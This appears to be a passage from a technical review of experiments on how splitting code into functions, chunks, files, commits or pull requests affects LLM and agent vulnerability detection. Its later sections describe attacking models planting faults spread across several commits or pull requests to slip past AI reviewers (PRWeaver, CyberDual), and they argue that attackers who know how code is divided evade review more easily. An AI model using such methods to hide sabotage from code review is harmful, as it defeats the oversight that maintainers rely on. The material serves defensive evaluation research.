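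In one example, a program takes a value from the request, or uses "DEFAULT" if there is none, then logs a message and sends the value to the database. The tool produces two gadgets, both of which leave out the logging. In one, the user's value reaches the database. In the other, only "DEFAULT" does, so an attacker has nothing to control.

Mächtle and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same test programs in three forms and asked it to find SQL injection, in which a user's input becomes part of a database command. The programs came from the OWASP Benchmark, an artificial collection of vulnerable and safe cases.

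| Code shown to GPT-4o | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single functions | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary slices | 100% | 100% |
| Trace gadgets | 95% | 62% |

GPT-4o flagged everything as vulnerable when given functions or ordinary slices. Only trace gadgets let the model distinguish vulnerable programs from safe ones at all, but they would have ranked last if the test had contained only vulnerable programs. The design of Lira and colleagues could produce the same misleading ranking.

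Mächtle and colleagues suggest that the gadgets helped because the gadget tool does part of the reasoning for the model. Many safe programs in the OWASP Benchmark seem to pass a user's input to the database but can never do so when they run, and the tool follows the possible paths. Shorter length alone is unlikely to explain the benefit, because even whole functions are usually short for GPT-4o. In another collection of test programs, the median function had 178 tokens, the median slice 165 and the median gadget 118.

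Newer models may need less of this help. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test in which user input appears to flow into a database query, but the program discards it. Of 13 Anthropic models tested, Opus 4.6 clearly got this right, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 were borderline.

The tool can also omit faulty code entirely. It produced no gadget for about 11% of the places where real applications accept requests, mostly because the analysis ran out of time or met an instruction for raising an error. It also ignores error-handling code, which may well contain security faults. A test of review by gadgets should count every fault in the missing code as undetected. Mächtle and colleagues warn that their method suits accidental vulnerabilities and doesn't protect against deliberate ones.

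### Long files and faults near the end

Giving a model the whole file avoids having to choose a slice, but it includes far more irrelevant code. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, tested whether models overlook faults in long files. They collected 794 files with published cross-site scripting, SQL injection or path traversal vulnerabilities (path traversal is when a user's input makes a program open files outside the intended folder), plus the repaired version of each file.

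Six models, all from 2024 or earlier, reviewed the files: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two versions of Mixtral. Each model had to say whether any line might contain a named type of vulnerability and, if so, copy out the line. It got credit if the repair had changed that line. For all three types, models were less likely to find the vulnerability in longer files and when it was further from the beginning.

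Faults in real files differ in more than file length and position, so Sovrano and colleagues also tested the same faults at different lengths and positions. They chose five vulnerabilities of each type and put the vulnerable code from each into a block of about 500 characters. They then built files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters and placed the block at every multiple of 500 characters, surrounded by other code from the same project. This made 106 versions of each fault. Detection again fell as files got longer and as faults appeared later in them, and position had the stronger effect. In the longest files, the models found faults mainly near the beginning.

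Sovrano and colleagues call this the "lost-in-the-end" effect. It differs from the pattern in many tests of long documents, where models recall the beginning and end better than the middle. The experiment controls length and position well, but it uses only 15 vulnerabilities. As with Heelan's repeated runs, testing hundreds of versions of a few vulnerabilities gives little evidence of how much the effect varies between vulnerabilities.

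The prompt asked for a single line, which may explain part of the effect. The reported scores imply that GPT-4o called about 759 of the 794 repaired files (96%) vulnerable, so it did little to decide whether a file was vulnerable and mainly chose which line to copy. If a model reads from the top and reports the first suspicious line, it will miss a real fault near the end whenever an earlier line looks dangerous, and longer files have more such lines. The errors are consistent with this, since the wrong lines that models chose in the longer files were mostly near the beginning.

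A different experiment by Mächtle and colleagues also suggests that length is only part of the problem. They asked models to predict the output of one short function while adding more and more unrelated functions to the prompt. Phi-4, a small model, fell from over 70% correct to around 10%, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 scored almost as well as before. In this task, the models were told which function to work on. A model searching for a fault has to consider every function, and GPT-4o did much worse at this in long files.

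An experimenter could test this explanation by asking the model for every suspicious line instead of one, then counting hits and false alarms. If detection still fell towards the end of the file, the model would be overlooking code there.

### Cutting files into chunks

Sovrano and colleagues then cut the 794 vulnerable files into chunks of 500, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,500 characters, without breaking any line in two. The model read each chunk separately. These are the results for GPT-4o at the chunk size that worked best for each type:

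| Vulnerability | Found in whole files | Found in chunks | Best chunk size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 57% | 67% | 6,500 characters |
| SQL injection | 51% | 65% | 1,500 characters |
| Cross-site scripting | 31% | 41% | 500 characters |

Across all models and types, the best chunk sizes raised detection by a relative average of 37%. This gain partly comes from choosing the best of four sizes after seeing the results. Chunking also gave the model many more attempts. The median file with cross-site scripting had 8,654 characters, which makes at least 18 chunks of 500 characters, and the model could name a line in each. A rise from 31% to 41% is not very impressive when the model can give up to 18 answers instead of one.

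Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that chunking increased false alarms, mostly because it removed context. For example, when the code that made a user's input safe was in another chunk, all six models flagged the line that inserted the input into a database query. A careful reviewer with only that chunk would probably flag the line too. Chunks of 500 characters, about half a typical function, gave the best detection of cross-site scripting, which suggests that the scoring rewards flagging lines that look dangerous.

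Some faults must have spanned more than one chunk, but there is no separate detection rate for them. A fault counted as found if the model copied any line that the repair had changed, from any chunk. For example, one vulnerability was in a web application that stores keys for remote login. Its repair changed a check on the key's contents and, about 75 lines later, the way the program built the name of the key's file. Smaller chunks would separate these two places, and a model that copied a line from either would get full credit even if it hadn't connected the two.

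Every vulnerability was repaired within one source file, so the experiment also excluded many faults that span files. It is fairly good evidence that older models find more suspicious lines when they read a file in parts, but it doesn't show that they find more spanning faults. The extra false alarms suggest that they miss some of the connections between chunks.

### One kernel bug in two amounts of code

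Finding the fault Heelan used does require connecting code in different places. The file server ksmbd keeps a user record for each session. When a client logs in again with Kerberos, a system for proving identity over a network, the server frees the old record before checking the new login. If the check fails, the function returns an error, but the session can still point to the freed memory. To see the danger, a reader has to know what the login check does to the pointer and how later code uses it.

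On the smaller input (roughly 27,000 tokens), o3 found this bug in 8 of 100 runs, compared with 1 of 100 on the larger one (roughly 100,000). The difference on this bug is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.035). However, o3 also produced 28 false reports on the smaller input. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs on the smaller input, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

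These counts don't include a previously unknown vulnerability, CVE-2025-37899, which Heelan found described in one of the reports from the runs on the larger input. In the code that handles a logoff command, one connection could free a user's record while another connection was still using it. The smaller input gave o3 a better chance of finding the first bug, but it covered only the command for setting up a session, so o3 couldn't have found the logoff bug from it. Smaller pieces for the other commands might also have revealed the logoff bug, but Heelan didn't run that comparison.

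## Whole repositories divided by program structure or explored by agents

Heelan decided what o3 would read, whereas a coding agent searches the repository and chooses which files to open. Nobody has to divide the code in advance, and the agent could in principle gather every part of a spanning fault. In practice, it reads only part of a large project before stopping. In the co-location model, *c* then depends on what the agent opens, which can change from run to run.

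### One session or hundreds

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories, the largest with about 123,000 lines. It used each repository as it stood on 1 January 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the repositories already contained and that their maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

An agent auditing a whole repository in a single session stopped after reporting a handful of bugs. Paina and colleagues then divided the files into 740 groups and started a new session for each. They gave most files with many calls to and from other files their own session and grouped the rest by directory, up to 60,000 tokens per group. In a third version, each session also received a description of the project, the full text of its files, and snippets of the callers and callees in other files.

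| Set-up | Bugs found, Claude Sonnet 5 | Cost | Bugs found, GPT-5.6 Luna | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session per repository | 0.6% | $94 | 0.9% | $1 |
| One session per group | 5.3% | $487 | 5.8% | $18 |
| One session per group, with added context | 7.9% | $421 | 7.6% | $15 |

The divided versions cost more, but for Sonnet the extra money can't explain the gain. The $421 would have paid for four or five rounds of single sessions, which together would have found under 3% of the bugs even if every round found different ones. For Luna it would have paid for about 15 rounds, so the same argument doesn't work.

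Every session could open any file in the repository, so this division hid no code. It mainly ensured that some session focused on each file. The experiment therefore supports dividing the work among agents, but not restricting what each agent can see.

The detection rates are low partly because agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers repair. A panel of models judged 84% of the reports that matched nothing on the list to be real bugs. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' reports but 9.9% of the maintainers' repairs, while missing entries in lookup or dispatch tables made up 0.7% of the reports and 5.1% of the repairs. A reader can often recognise a wrong comparison from one place in the code, but usually needs to know what the rest of the program expects to notice a missing entry. This fits the idea that agents are weaker on spanning faults, but Paina and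 colleagues didn't label which bugs were spanning faults.

### Context built for each function

The system in *Antaeus* gives the model less freedom by working through a list of functions and preparing the context for each one. It looks for logic vulnerabilities, in which a program lets someone do or see something they shouldn't, even though each operation is valid on its own.

For example, a public function in libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines, sets how long libvirt waits for a reply from a virtual machine. Every line is correct, but the function doesn't reject clients with read-only access, so they can set the wait to zero and disrupt the service. Comparable functions make this check with a single line. The functions don't need to call one another, so a slice containing the faulty one could easily leave out the others.

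Antaeus first discards functions that contain no security-related keywords. A model then ranks the rest using only each function's signature and the names of the functions it calls. These steps reduced 186,859 functions to 6,112 across two searches, one for faulty access control and one for leaked information. All 35 vulnerable functions in the test remained.

For each function on the list, Antaeus collects the code of its direct callees and the definitions of the macros, constants and types it uses. It adds a summary of the repository, which a model writes once, describing who uses the software, what it protects and where less trusted users can reach it. The reviewing model must name each sensitive operation and the conditions that would make it safe. Antaeus then drops any complaint that recurs across many similar operations in the project, since it probably reflects a convention. With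 Opus 4.7, this last step removed 25% of the false positives and none of the correct findings.

The test used 35 C and C++ repositories, each with one known vulnerability. Seven of the vulnerabilities became public after the models' training data ended. A finding counted only if it identified the right operation and explained the missing condition. Each method ran three times, and the averages below are based on how many of those runs found each vulnerability.

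| Method | Found in at least one run | Average per run | False positives per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus, Opus 4.7 | 20 | 17.3 | 1,732 |
| Functions without context, Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7.3 | 2,009 |
| Agent with Antaeus's list, Opus 4.7 | 13 | 6.3 | 1,060 |
| Agent alone, Opus 4.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 410 |
| Agent with Antaeus's list, Opus 4.8 | 9 | 3.7 | 598 |
| Agent alone, Opus 4.8 | 7 | 4.0 | 240 |

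The usual comparison is 20 against 13, but those totals flatter the agent, whose successes changed from run to run. When Antaeus found a vulnerability at all, it found it in 87% of runs, compared with 49% for the agent that had the list. (The figures for the Opus 4.7 agent alone may be too low. In 28 of the 35 repositories, at least one of its runs produced no false positives whatever, so a run may have failed.)

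Antaeus raised about 50 false positives per repository in each run, while the Opus 4.8 agent alone raised about 7. In an average run, Antaeus raised 100 false positives for each vulnerability it found, and the agent raised 60. Some of these reports may describe real vulnerabilities that nobody has confirmed, but a maintainer would still have to check them all.

The agents raised fewer false alarms partly because they inspected fewer functions. Even with the ranked list, they opened only some of them. An agent can therefore miss a fault because it never opened the faulty code or because it read the code without recognising the problem. The list raised the Opus 4.7 agent's total from 5 to 13, which suggests that unopened code caused many of its misses, but it raised the Opus 4.8 agent's total only from 7 to 9. Logging everything the agent opens can separate the two causes. Then *c* is the share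 of faults whose necessary lines all appear in the log, and *p*₁ is the detection rate for those faults.

The comparison with functions reviewed without context is more direct, because both methods examined every function under consideration with the same model. Context more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities found. Leaving out the callees and definitions reduced Antaeus's total from 20 to 13, and leaving out the repository summary reduced it to 11. Antaeus found the libvirt fault only when it had the summary. A short description can therefore restore some of what splitting removes, without showing the reviewer all the code. Antaeus cost about $530, compared with $40 for the functions alone. But more runs on the functions alone would probably not have matched Antaeus's total, because three runs together found only 9 vulnerabilities, compared with an average of 7.3 per run.

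### Paths that agents don't follow

Agents did much better in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, which tested them on 110 known memory errors in C and C++ projects. Codex found 66 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 65, or about 60% each. Of their 407 warnings, 32% matched a known vulnerability. RepoAudit, a specialised system that follows a fixed procedure, found 2 of the 110 using the same model as Codex. Free exploration therefore did better than a fixed procedure, the opposite of the result for Antaeus.

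Codex with GPT-5.4 found none of the 35 logic vulnerabilities in the other test. This is likely partly because memory errors look similar in every project, whereas a missing permission check depends on the project's own rules. In the project-scale study, reporting the vulnerable points in the program was also enough for credit, while Antaeus had to explain the missing condition as well. The memory errors had all been published, so the models may have memorized some of them.

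The project-scale study traced 80 of the agents' 89 misses to two causes. Either the agent didn't realise that a project-specific function was relevant, or it never examined the place where the program used that function. For example, one Linux kernel leak involved memory allocated by `nlmsg_new`. Both agents searched the file, which had more than 17,000 lines, but neither recognised `nlmsg_new` as an allocation function. The vulnerabilities the agents missed tended to be in larger files.

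The researchers then gave the agents a list of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory. Codex's detection of memory leaks rose from 34 to 45 out of 50, and Claude Code's rose from 40 to 48. An agent's choice of search terms therefore matters much as the choice of slicing criteria does. RepoAudit's detection rose from 0 to 24, so starting in the wrong places caused much of its failure.

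An agent can open the right file and still miss the bug. In the image program ImageMagick, a function returned early without releasing some memory. Claude Code judged the code safe because the function released the memory further down, on a line that the early return skipped.

Incomplete reading can also cause false alarms. Claude Code reported a leak in a kernel function that returned an error without releasing memory, but the function's caller released it. About a fifth of Claude Code's 103 false alarms on current projects came from failing to follow data between functions, files or modules.

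### Separating the search from the judgement

*DREA* divides the work between a planner model and a smaller explorer model. The planner receives a function, generates a hypothesis about how an attacker might exploit it, and requests evidence. The explorer searches the repository and returns relevant code and a summary of what it found. The planner then revises its hypothesis and requests more evidence, typically for about ten rounds.

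In one case, the function `publish` checked whether a user had permission to publish but not whether the permission applied to the particular draft. The explorer found that related functions passed the draft to the permission check, and that the default policy let any user publish. The planner needed both facts, which were outside the function it started from.

The test used 100 pairs of vulnerable and repaired Python functions. With DeepSeek-V3.2 making the judgement, the results were:

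| What the model could use | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Both versions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function | 39% | 32% | 19% |
| The whole file | 57% | 41% | 26% |
| Repository search by a single agent | 73% | 64% | 24% |
| DREA's planner and explorer | 80% | 45% | 42% |

The single agent could search the same repository as DREA, but it judged no more pairs correctly than a model given the whole file. It processed about 442,000 tokens per function, mostly raw code, while DREA's planner processed 88,000. The excess code may have made it report vulnerabilities too often. But DREA used a different model for the search, so dividing the work may not explain the whole difference. DREA's advantage over a model given only the function was smaller with the other two planners, at 8 and 9 percentage points for pairs judged correctly.

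The gain in detection also shrinks when the model has to explain the fault. A judging model accepted the explanation for 36 of DREA's 80 detections and for 23 of the 39 made from the function alone. Counting only accepted explanations, searching the repository raised detection by 13 points instead of 41. DREA used 37% more tokens on the vulnerabilities it missed than on those it found, so reading more didn't guarantee detection.

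All the tests supplied the right function at the start as an oracle piece, so they don't show whether DREA could find it in a repository. An agent could also request slices instead of searching text. Lekssays used codebadger to have a model trace a value through the image library libtiff. The model found a previously unreported buffer overflow and produced an input that triggered it, but one success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

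### Planted faults in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seven teams' complete automated systems on planted vulnerabilities in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The systems searched 54 million lines of real C and Java software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and repaired 43. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted.

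The 86% counts a fault as found if any team found it. NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* credits the runner-up's system with 28 vulnerabilities, so that system found at most 44% of the planted ones. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that, to prove a find, a system had to supply a PoC that caused a crash. Some tasks supplied a whole codebase, and others a codebase with a set of changes applied. Comparing the two would help measure the effect of reviewing changes, but only if the same faults appeared in both.

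None of these totals separates faults that cross files from the rest. DARPA promised to release the challenges and the systems' records, so a researcher could label which of the 63 faults cross files and compare detection rates for the two groups. The seven teams combined missed only nine faults, too few to analyse, so the comparison would have to use each team's results separately.

### The missing test of clusters

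No published experiment appears to have compared clusters with slices or whole files on the same faults. Researchers cluster code for other purposes. *RepoSummary* (2025) groups files and then functions to write documentation. *Vector Graph-Based Repository Understanding for Issue-Driven File Retrieval* (2025) divides the 83 files of Flask, a Python web framework, into 16 groups by meaning and, separately, by their links, to help find the files relevant to a reported problem. Neither purpose requires a cluster to contain all the code that makes a fault recognisable. The experiment by Paina and colleagues comes closer, but it compared directory groups with undivided repositories, and its agents could look outside the group.

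The missing experiment would plant proven faults in several dozen projects and divide each project in five ways: into whole files, directories, call-graph communities, groups of code with similar meaning, and slices from a fixed list of criteria. The first step would be to calculate *c* for each scheme, because this needs no reviews. The same model would then review every version with the same total number of tokens and no access to code outside the piece under review. Repaired copies would serve as controls. Repeating the reviews with search tools would show how much of any loss an agent can recover. If two schemes disagreed on a fifth of the spanning faults, about 155 spanning faults would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them, and comparing all five schemes would require more.

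## Changes reviewed one at a time or together

When a team reviews each change before adding it to the project, a fault can be spread across changes that are reviewed separately. Two experiments from 2026 planted such faults in real projects and showed reviewers the same fault in more than one form. They are the most direct tests so far of how this kind of splitting affects detection.

### The same attack in one pull request or several

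For PRWeaver, Wang and colleagues built 208 attacks on ten open-source web projects, nearly all in Python. The attacks break rules such as those on access, payments and private data. Each attack has two to eight parts, usually two or three. All of them passed the necessity test, so each attack's PoC works only when every part is present.

One version of each attack puts all the parts in a single pull request. Another gives each part its own pull request, and the project merges them in order. Both leave the program with the same vulnerability. The reviewing tool receives one pull request at a time, along with the project as it stands at that point, and can search the rest of the code and its history. An attack counts as detected if a finding from any review identifies what the attack makes possible and attributes it to a pull request containing part of the attack. A language model scored the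 findings without being shown which tool or version had produced them.

These are the detection rates for the six combinations of tool and model:

| Tool | Model | One pull request | Several pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42% | 47% |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 79% |
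| Copilot Code Review | GPT-5.4 mini | 64% | 65% |
| Copilot Code Review | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 62% |

Splitting the attack never lowered detection and raised it by 2.5 points on average. But splitting also gave the tools more chances to catch the attack. If a tool has a 26% chance of catching an attack in each of three independent reviews, it will catch 60% of attacks overall, the same as a single review of the combined attack with a 60% chance. Each separate review could therefore be much less effective than the combined one without lowering the score. Wang and colleagues chose this measure because a project that reviews every change does get several chances.

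The tools could also look up the earlier parts, which are already in the project's files by the time a tool reviews the last pull request. An agent that opens those files has all the code it needs, so PRWeaver measures the effect of the boundaries between changes when no code is hidden. Its results may not apply to a reviewer who sees only the altered lines, or to a tool that doesn't search widely. GitHub (2025) says its Copilot reviewer gathers code, directory structure and references from the whole project. But when Chen and colleagues tested CodeRabbit, it named none of the flaws that needed evidence from untouched files.

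A tool may find every part of an attack and still not recognise the attack. In one case, a tool described both parts correctly but mistook them for deliberate trade-offs, so it reported no vulnerability.

Wang and colleagues ran each combination of attack, version and tool only once. If a fifth of the attacks had different results in the two versions, the 95% interval for each row of the table would extend about 6 points either way. For Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which scored 79% on both versions, that would not rule out a 5-point loss. None of the six rows shows a loss, which is some reassurance, but the rows aren't independent, because all six cover the same attacks, three use the same model, and just over half of the attacks were in two projects, Pretix and Django.

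Some of the 208 attacks may also look wrong from one part alone, since the necessity test doesn't exclude such attacks, and splitting would do little to hide them. Detection of attacks that show only when the parts are read together could have fallen while detection of the others rose, but the published rates don't separate the two groups.

Given these results, the boundaries between changes probably didn't cause a large loss of detection for tools that could search the repository. The results don't show that the boundaries are harmless, and they provide no evidence that reviewing one change at a time works as well for readers who can't or don't look beyond that change. The only comparable trial with people was too small to rule out a serious loss.

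### Adding unrelated changes

Real projects merge many other changes between the parts of an attack. Wang and colleagues imitated this by inserting pull requests from each project's history. They then had three tools, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, review the pull requests either one at a time or all in a single session.

| Tool | One at a time, none added | One at a time, 24 added | Together, none added | Together, 24 added |
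|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 60% | 50% | 56% | 16% |
| Claude Code | 71% | 60% | 67% | 22% |
| Copilot Code Review | 62% | 54% | 61% | 22% |

With 24 unrelated changes included, reviewing everything together detected 16% to 22% of the attacks, while reviewing one change at a time detected 50% to 60%. Seeing all the parts of an attack at once did not make up for the unrelated code the reviewer saw with them.

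This comparison isn't entirely fair to the combined review, because reviewing the three parts of an attack and 24 unrelated changes one at a time takes 27 sessions, while reviewing them together takes only one. Paina and colleagues found that agents auditing whole repositories in one session tend to stop after a handful of findings. Repeating the combined review 27 times and pooling the findings would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in effort.

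The scoring rule may also have widened the gap. A tool gets no credit if it describes the attack correctly but blames an unrelated pull request, which is an easy mistake with 27 pull requests to choose from but impossible when the attack is the only one. Still, a drop of about 40 points is too large to attribute to noise from single runs.

Reviewing one change at a time also gives a tool more chances to raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues didn't report false alarms, so we can't tell which way of reviewing gives a maintainer more correct findings for the same amount of checking.

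Detection also fell when the tools reviewed one change at a time, by 8 to 11 points as the number of unrelated changes rose from 0 to 24. This is harder to explain, since the unrelated changes were not in the pull request under review. The earlier parts of the attack may have been further back in the project's history, where the tools were less likely to look. Detection fell by a similar amount across the full set of six combinations with 16 unrelated changes. The largest drops, 13 points each, were for OpenCodeReview with DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which had been the weakest and the strongest combinations.

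Wang and colleagues tested the value of history directly by disabling the commands for inspecting it. With 16 unrelated changes, detection fell from 55% to 44% for OpenCodeReview, from 65% to 61% for Claude Code and from 56% to 52% for Copilot. The current files still contained every part merged so far, but the tools lost the record of which lines were new and which changes had introduced them. The drop of 4 to 11 points therefore estimates how much that record contributes to detection. Hiding the earlier code might reduce detection much more, but PRWeaver has no condition that hides it.

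### Showing only the altered commits

In CyberDual, the contest between attacking and reviewing models, Yang and colleagues tested surplus code in another way, using 14 popular C and C++ libraries, including curl and xz. In some attacks, the attacker submitted a single *commit* (one recorded change in a project's history). In others, the attacker received 50 to 199 recent commits by the project's own maintainers and had to spread a memory error over at least two of them. The reviewer then received the whole run of commits, which Yang and colleagues call a maintenance window.

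The three reviewers were Claude Code with Sonnet 5, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-6-Sol. They could run the code and were expected to repair any fault they found. A reviewer caught an attack if the repaired program still built and the PoC no longer crashed it. Undoing the entire change didn't count. Of 1,088 working attacks, the three caught 85%, 88% and 91%.

Those totals combine two quite different results. The following table gives the share of attacks that still worked after review, with the first row calculated from the reported counts:

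| Attacks | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 661 in a single commit | 8% | 7% | 3% |
| 427 in a window of commits | 24% | 17% | 19% |

The same pattern appeared in a smaller test on V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. Sonnet 5 caught 71 of 74 attacks in single commits but 22 of 32 in windows, and GPT-6-Sol caught 69 of 74 and 16 of 32. However, the attacks in windows differed from those in single commits and may have been harder to find for reasons unrelated to the amount of code.

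Yang and colleagues therefore ran a paired comparison in which Sonnet 5 reviewed 143 of the window attacks on the 14 libraries again, this time in a reduced view. This view contained only the commits the attacker had altered and any later commits that couldn't be applied without them. The other commits became part of the existing code, which Sonnet 5 could consult but wasn't asked to review. The final program was byte-for-byte identical in both views.

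| | Caught in reduced view | Missed in reduced view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Caught in full window** | 108 | 6 | 114 |
| **Missed in full window** | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| **Total** | 129 | 14 | 143 |

Sonnet 5 caught 80% of the attacks in the full window and 90% in the reduced view. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar test, *p* = 0.006; 95% interval about 4 to 17 points). Removing the surplus commits from the review cut the number of misses from 29 to 14.

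The three attacking models in this comparison produced 182 working window attacks, but only 143 were paired, and Yang and colleagues don't explain why. Including the other 39 probably wouldn't change the result much, because the reported counts imply that Sonnet 5 missed about 9 of them (23%) in the full window, close to the 20% it missed among the paired attacks.

The reduced view is an oracle piece, because only someone who knew which commits the attacker had altered could have assembled it. It indicates how much a perfect method of selecting commits would help this reviewer. A real tool would lack that knowledge and might instead group commits that change the same functions or functions that call one another. It would lose some of the 10 points whenever it split an attack across groups or filled a group with irrelevant commits. The figure isn't a limit on every scheme, though, because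 reviewing each commit in its own session would give the reviewer many more chances to catch the attack. CyberDual didn't try that.

CyberDual also didn't vary the boundaries between commits. Yang and colleagues propose showing the same final code once as a single combined change and once as a series of commits, but they haven't run that experiment, so the evidence that boundaries matter little comes from PRWeaver alone. Both experiments found that surplus code makes attacks harder to detect. It lowered detection by about 10 points for Sonnet 5 in CyberDual and by about 40 for the three tools in PRWeaver. In PRWeaver, where both effects can be compared, surplus code reduced detection far more than boundaries did.

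The two losses differ greatly in size, even though CyberDual's windows contained more commits. Sonnet 5 is a stronger model than Haiku 4.5, and it could run the program to test a suspicion. CyberDual's reviewers also had instructions saying that a fault might appear only when several commits combined, a warning few reviewers in ordinary projects would get. The kinds of fault differed too, and while a memory checker can confirm a memory error, no standard tool can confirm that a payment rule is wrong.

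### Lines that reviewers never read

Review records suggest that surplus code causes some misses because the reviewer never displays the lines that the attacker planted. Yang and colleagues checked the records for this. Among the window attacks that each reviewer missed, Sonnet 5 had displayed none of the planted lines in 38% of cases, GPT-6-Sol in 36% and Opus 4.8 in 11%. In every catch for which they could read the record, the reviewer had displayed at least one planted line.

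Sonnet 5 missed 24% of window attacks, and in 38% of those misses it had read none of the planted code, which comes to about 9 of every 100 attacks. That is close to the 10 points it gained in the reduced view, which fits the idea that the reduced view helped mainly by making sure the reviewer read the right commits. In the co-location model, surplus code would then lower *c*, the share of faults whose code the reviewer has in view, more than it lowers *p*₁. But the match could be a coincidence, and seeing one planted line is a much weaker condition than seeing all the lines a reader needs.

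The token limit doesn't seem to be why the reviewers skipped code. Each could write up to 250,000 tokens per review, but the median review of a window used 45,000 for Sonnet 5, 24,000 for Opus 4.8 and 8,000 for GPT-6-Sol. They usually stopped because they judged they had finished. A simple remedy would be to require the reviewer to open every changed line. Yang and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it.

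However, reading the code was often not enough. Most of Opus 4.8's misses were in code it had looked at. In one window from the image library libheif, Sonnet 5 approved the change even though it had the reduced view, opened both altered commits and ran the tests with a memory checker. No way of dividing the commits would have prevented that miss.

Using more than one reviewer helped more. In windows, the three reviewers mostly missed different attacks, and all three missed only 17 of the 427 (4%). If their misses had been fully independent, the expected number would have been between three and four, so some attacks were hard for everyone. Together, three reviews of the same undivided window missed far fewer attacks than any single review, which supports the suspicion that part of the advantage of split changes in PRWeaver comes from the number of reviews.

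CyberDual's scoring is strict in one respect, because a reviewer who rejects an attack but repairs the wrong code gets no credit. This happened in 71 of the 83 window attacks that were scored as surviving GPT-6-Sol's review. If a project had discarded every window that GPT-6-Sol rejected, at most 12 of the 427 attacks would have got through.

Every window contained an attack, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the reviewers reject harmless changes. We therefore can't tell from the rejections alone whether a reviewer is good or simply rejects everything. The reports on caught attacks are stronger evidence, because for each reviewer at least 92% of them named the fault's location. Some of the repairs may still have worked by removing a feature the project needed, because the grader checked only that the program built and didn't crash on the PoC.

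### Accidental faults that arrived in one change

A fault can be hard to find even when one change contains all its parts. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes to nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of the changes had accidentally introduced a vulnerability, and a few were repairs that had failed to remove one. The models reviewed each change whole, with access to the repository, and a vulnerability counted as found only if the model explained its cause. The best model found 78% of the vulnerabilities and the worst found 33%.

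Detection depended on how many files a reader needs to understand the fault. Averaged over the eight models, it was 70% when the cause lay in one file and 39% when it involved five or more. Larger changes tend to involve more files, but size doesn't account for the whole difference:

| Files in the change | Cause in one file | Cause in more files |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 77% | 55% (two or more) |
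| 6 or more | 59% | 39% (five or more) |

The comparison uses different faults, so it can't prove that the number of files makes them hard to detect. Faults spread over many files may also be subtler, and many of them were in V8, where the models did worst. Outside V8, the gap was smaller (70% against 52%), and only eight faults there involved five or more files. Still, the comparison suggests that some of the difficulty of detecting spanning faults is present even without splitting. Researchers who find a low detection rate for spanning faults in separate changes therefore need to measure the rate for the same faults in one change before attributing the low rate to splitting.

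The size of the change was only weakly related to detection here, whereas surplus code had a large effect in the other two experiments. The range of sizes probably explains the difference. The median change altered 173 lines in four files, and none altered more than 2,000 lines or 30 files. The models had opened a file containing the fault in more than 98% of their misses, and in two thirds of the misses they reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong cause. Surplus code may have little effect on detection until there is so much that the reviewer skips some of it.

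Evidence from ordinary reviews also gives little support to the rule that smaller changes are always safer. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) traced bugs found after review in a large set of real pull requests. These bugs were least common in pull requests of around ten files and more common in very small and very large ones. They were also more common in files that appeared later in a pull request. But the study compared different pull requests, not the same work divided in different ways. Many of the very small ones may have been quick repairs to already fragile code, in which case making other changes that small would not give them the same rate of bugs.

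In August 2026, GitHub (2026) removed its Copilot reviewer's limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines per pull request. A team worried about faults spread over several changes could now submit a month's work as one pull request. Judging by the PRWeaver and CyberDual results, this would probably make such faults harder to find, unless the team could leave out most of the unrelated code or pay for several reviews of the whole pull request.

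## Red teams that know how the code will be divided

In an invented example, a program has four modules, A, B, C and D. One reviewer reads A and B, and another reads C and D. A fault that spans two modules has an 80% chance of being detected if the same reviewer reads both, and a 20% chance if different reviewers do.

An experimenter who ignores the pairing might plant faults in two modules chosen at random. Two of the six possible choices match the pairing, so the measured detection rate would be

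⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 20% = 40%

An attacker who knows the pairing would use one of the other four choices, such as A and C, and be detected only 20% of the time. In the co-location model, *c* falls from one third to zero.

A better scheme can widen the gap. Suppose the pairing follows the links between modules so well that it co-locates three quarters of accidental spanning faults. Reviewers then detect 65% of all accidental spanning faults, but the attacker still faces a 20% chance of detection. To measure the attacker's figure, an experimenter needs a *red team*, people or models that attack a system on its owner's behalf, and has to tell it how the code will be divided.

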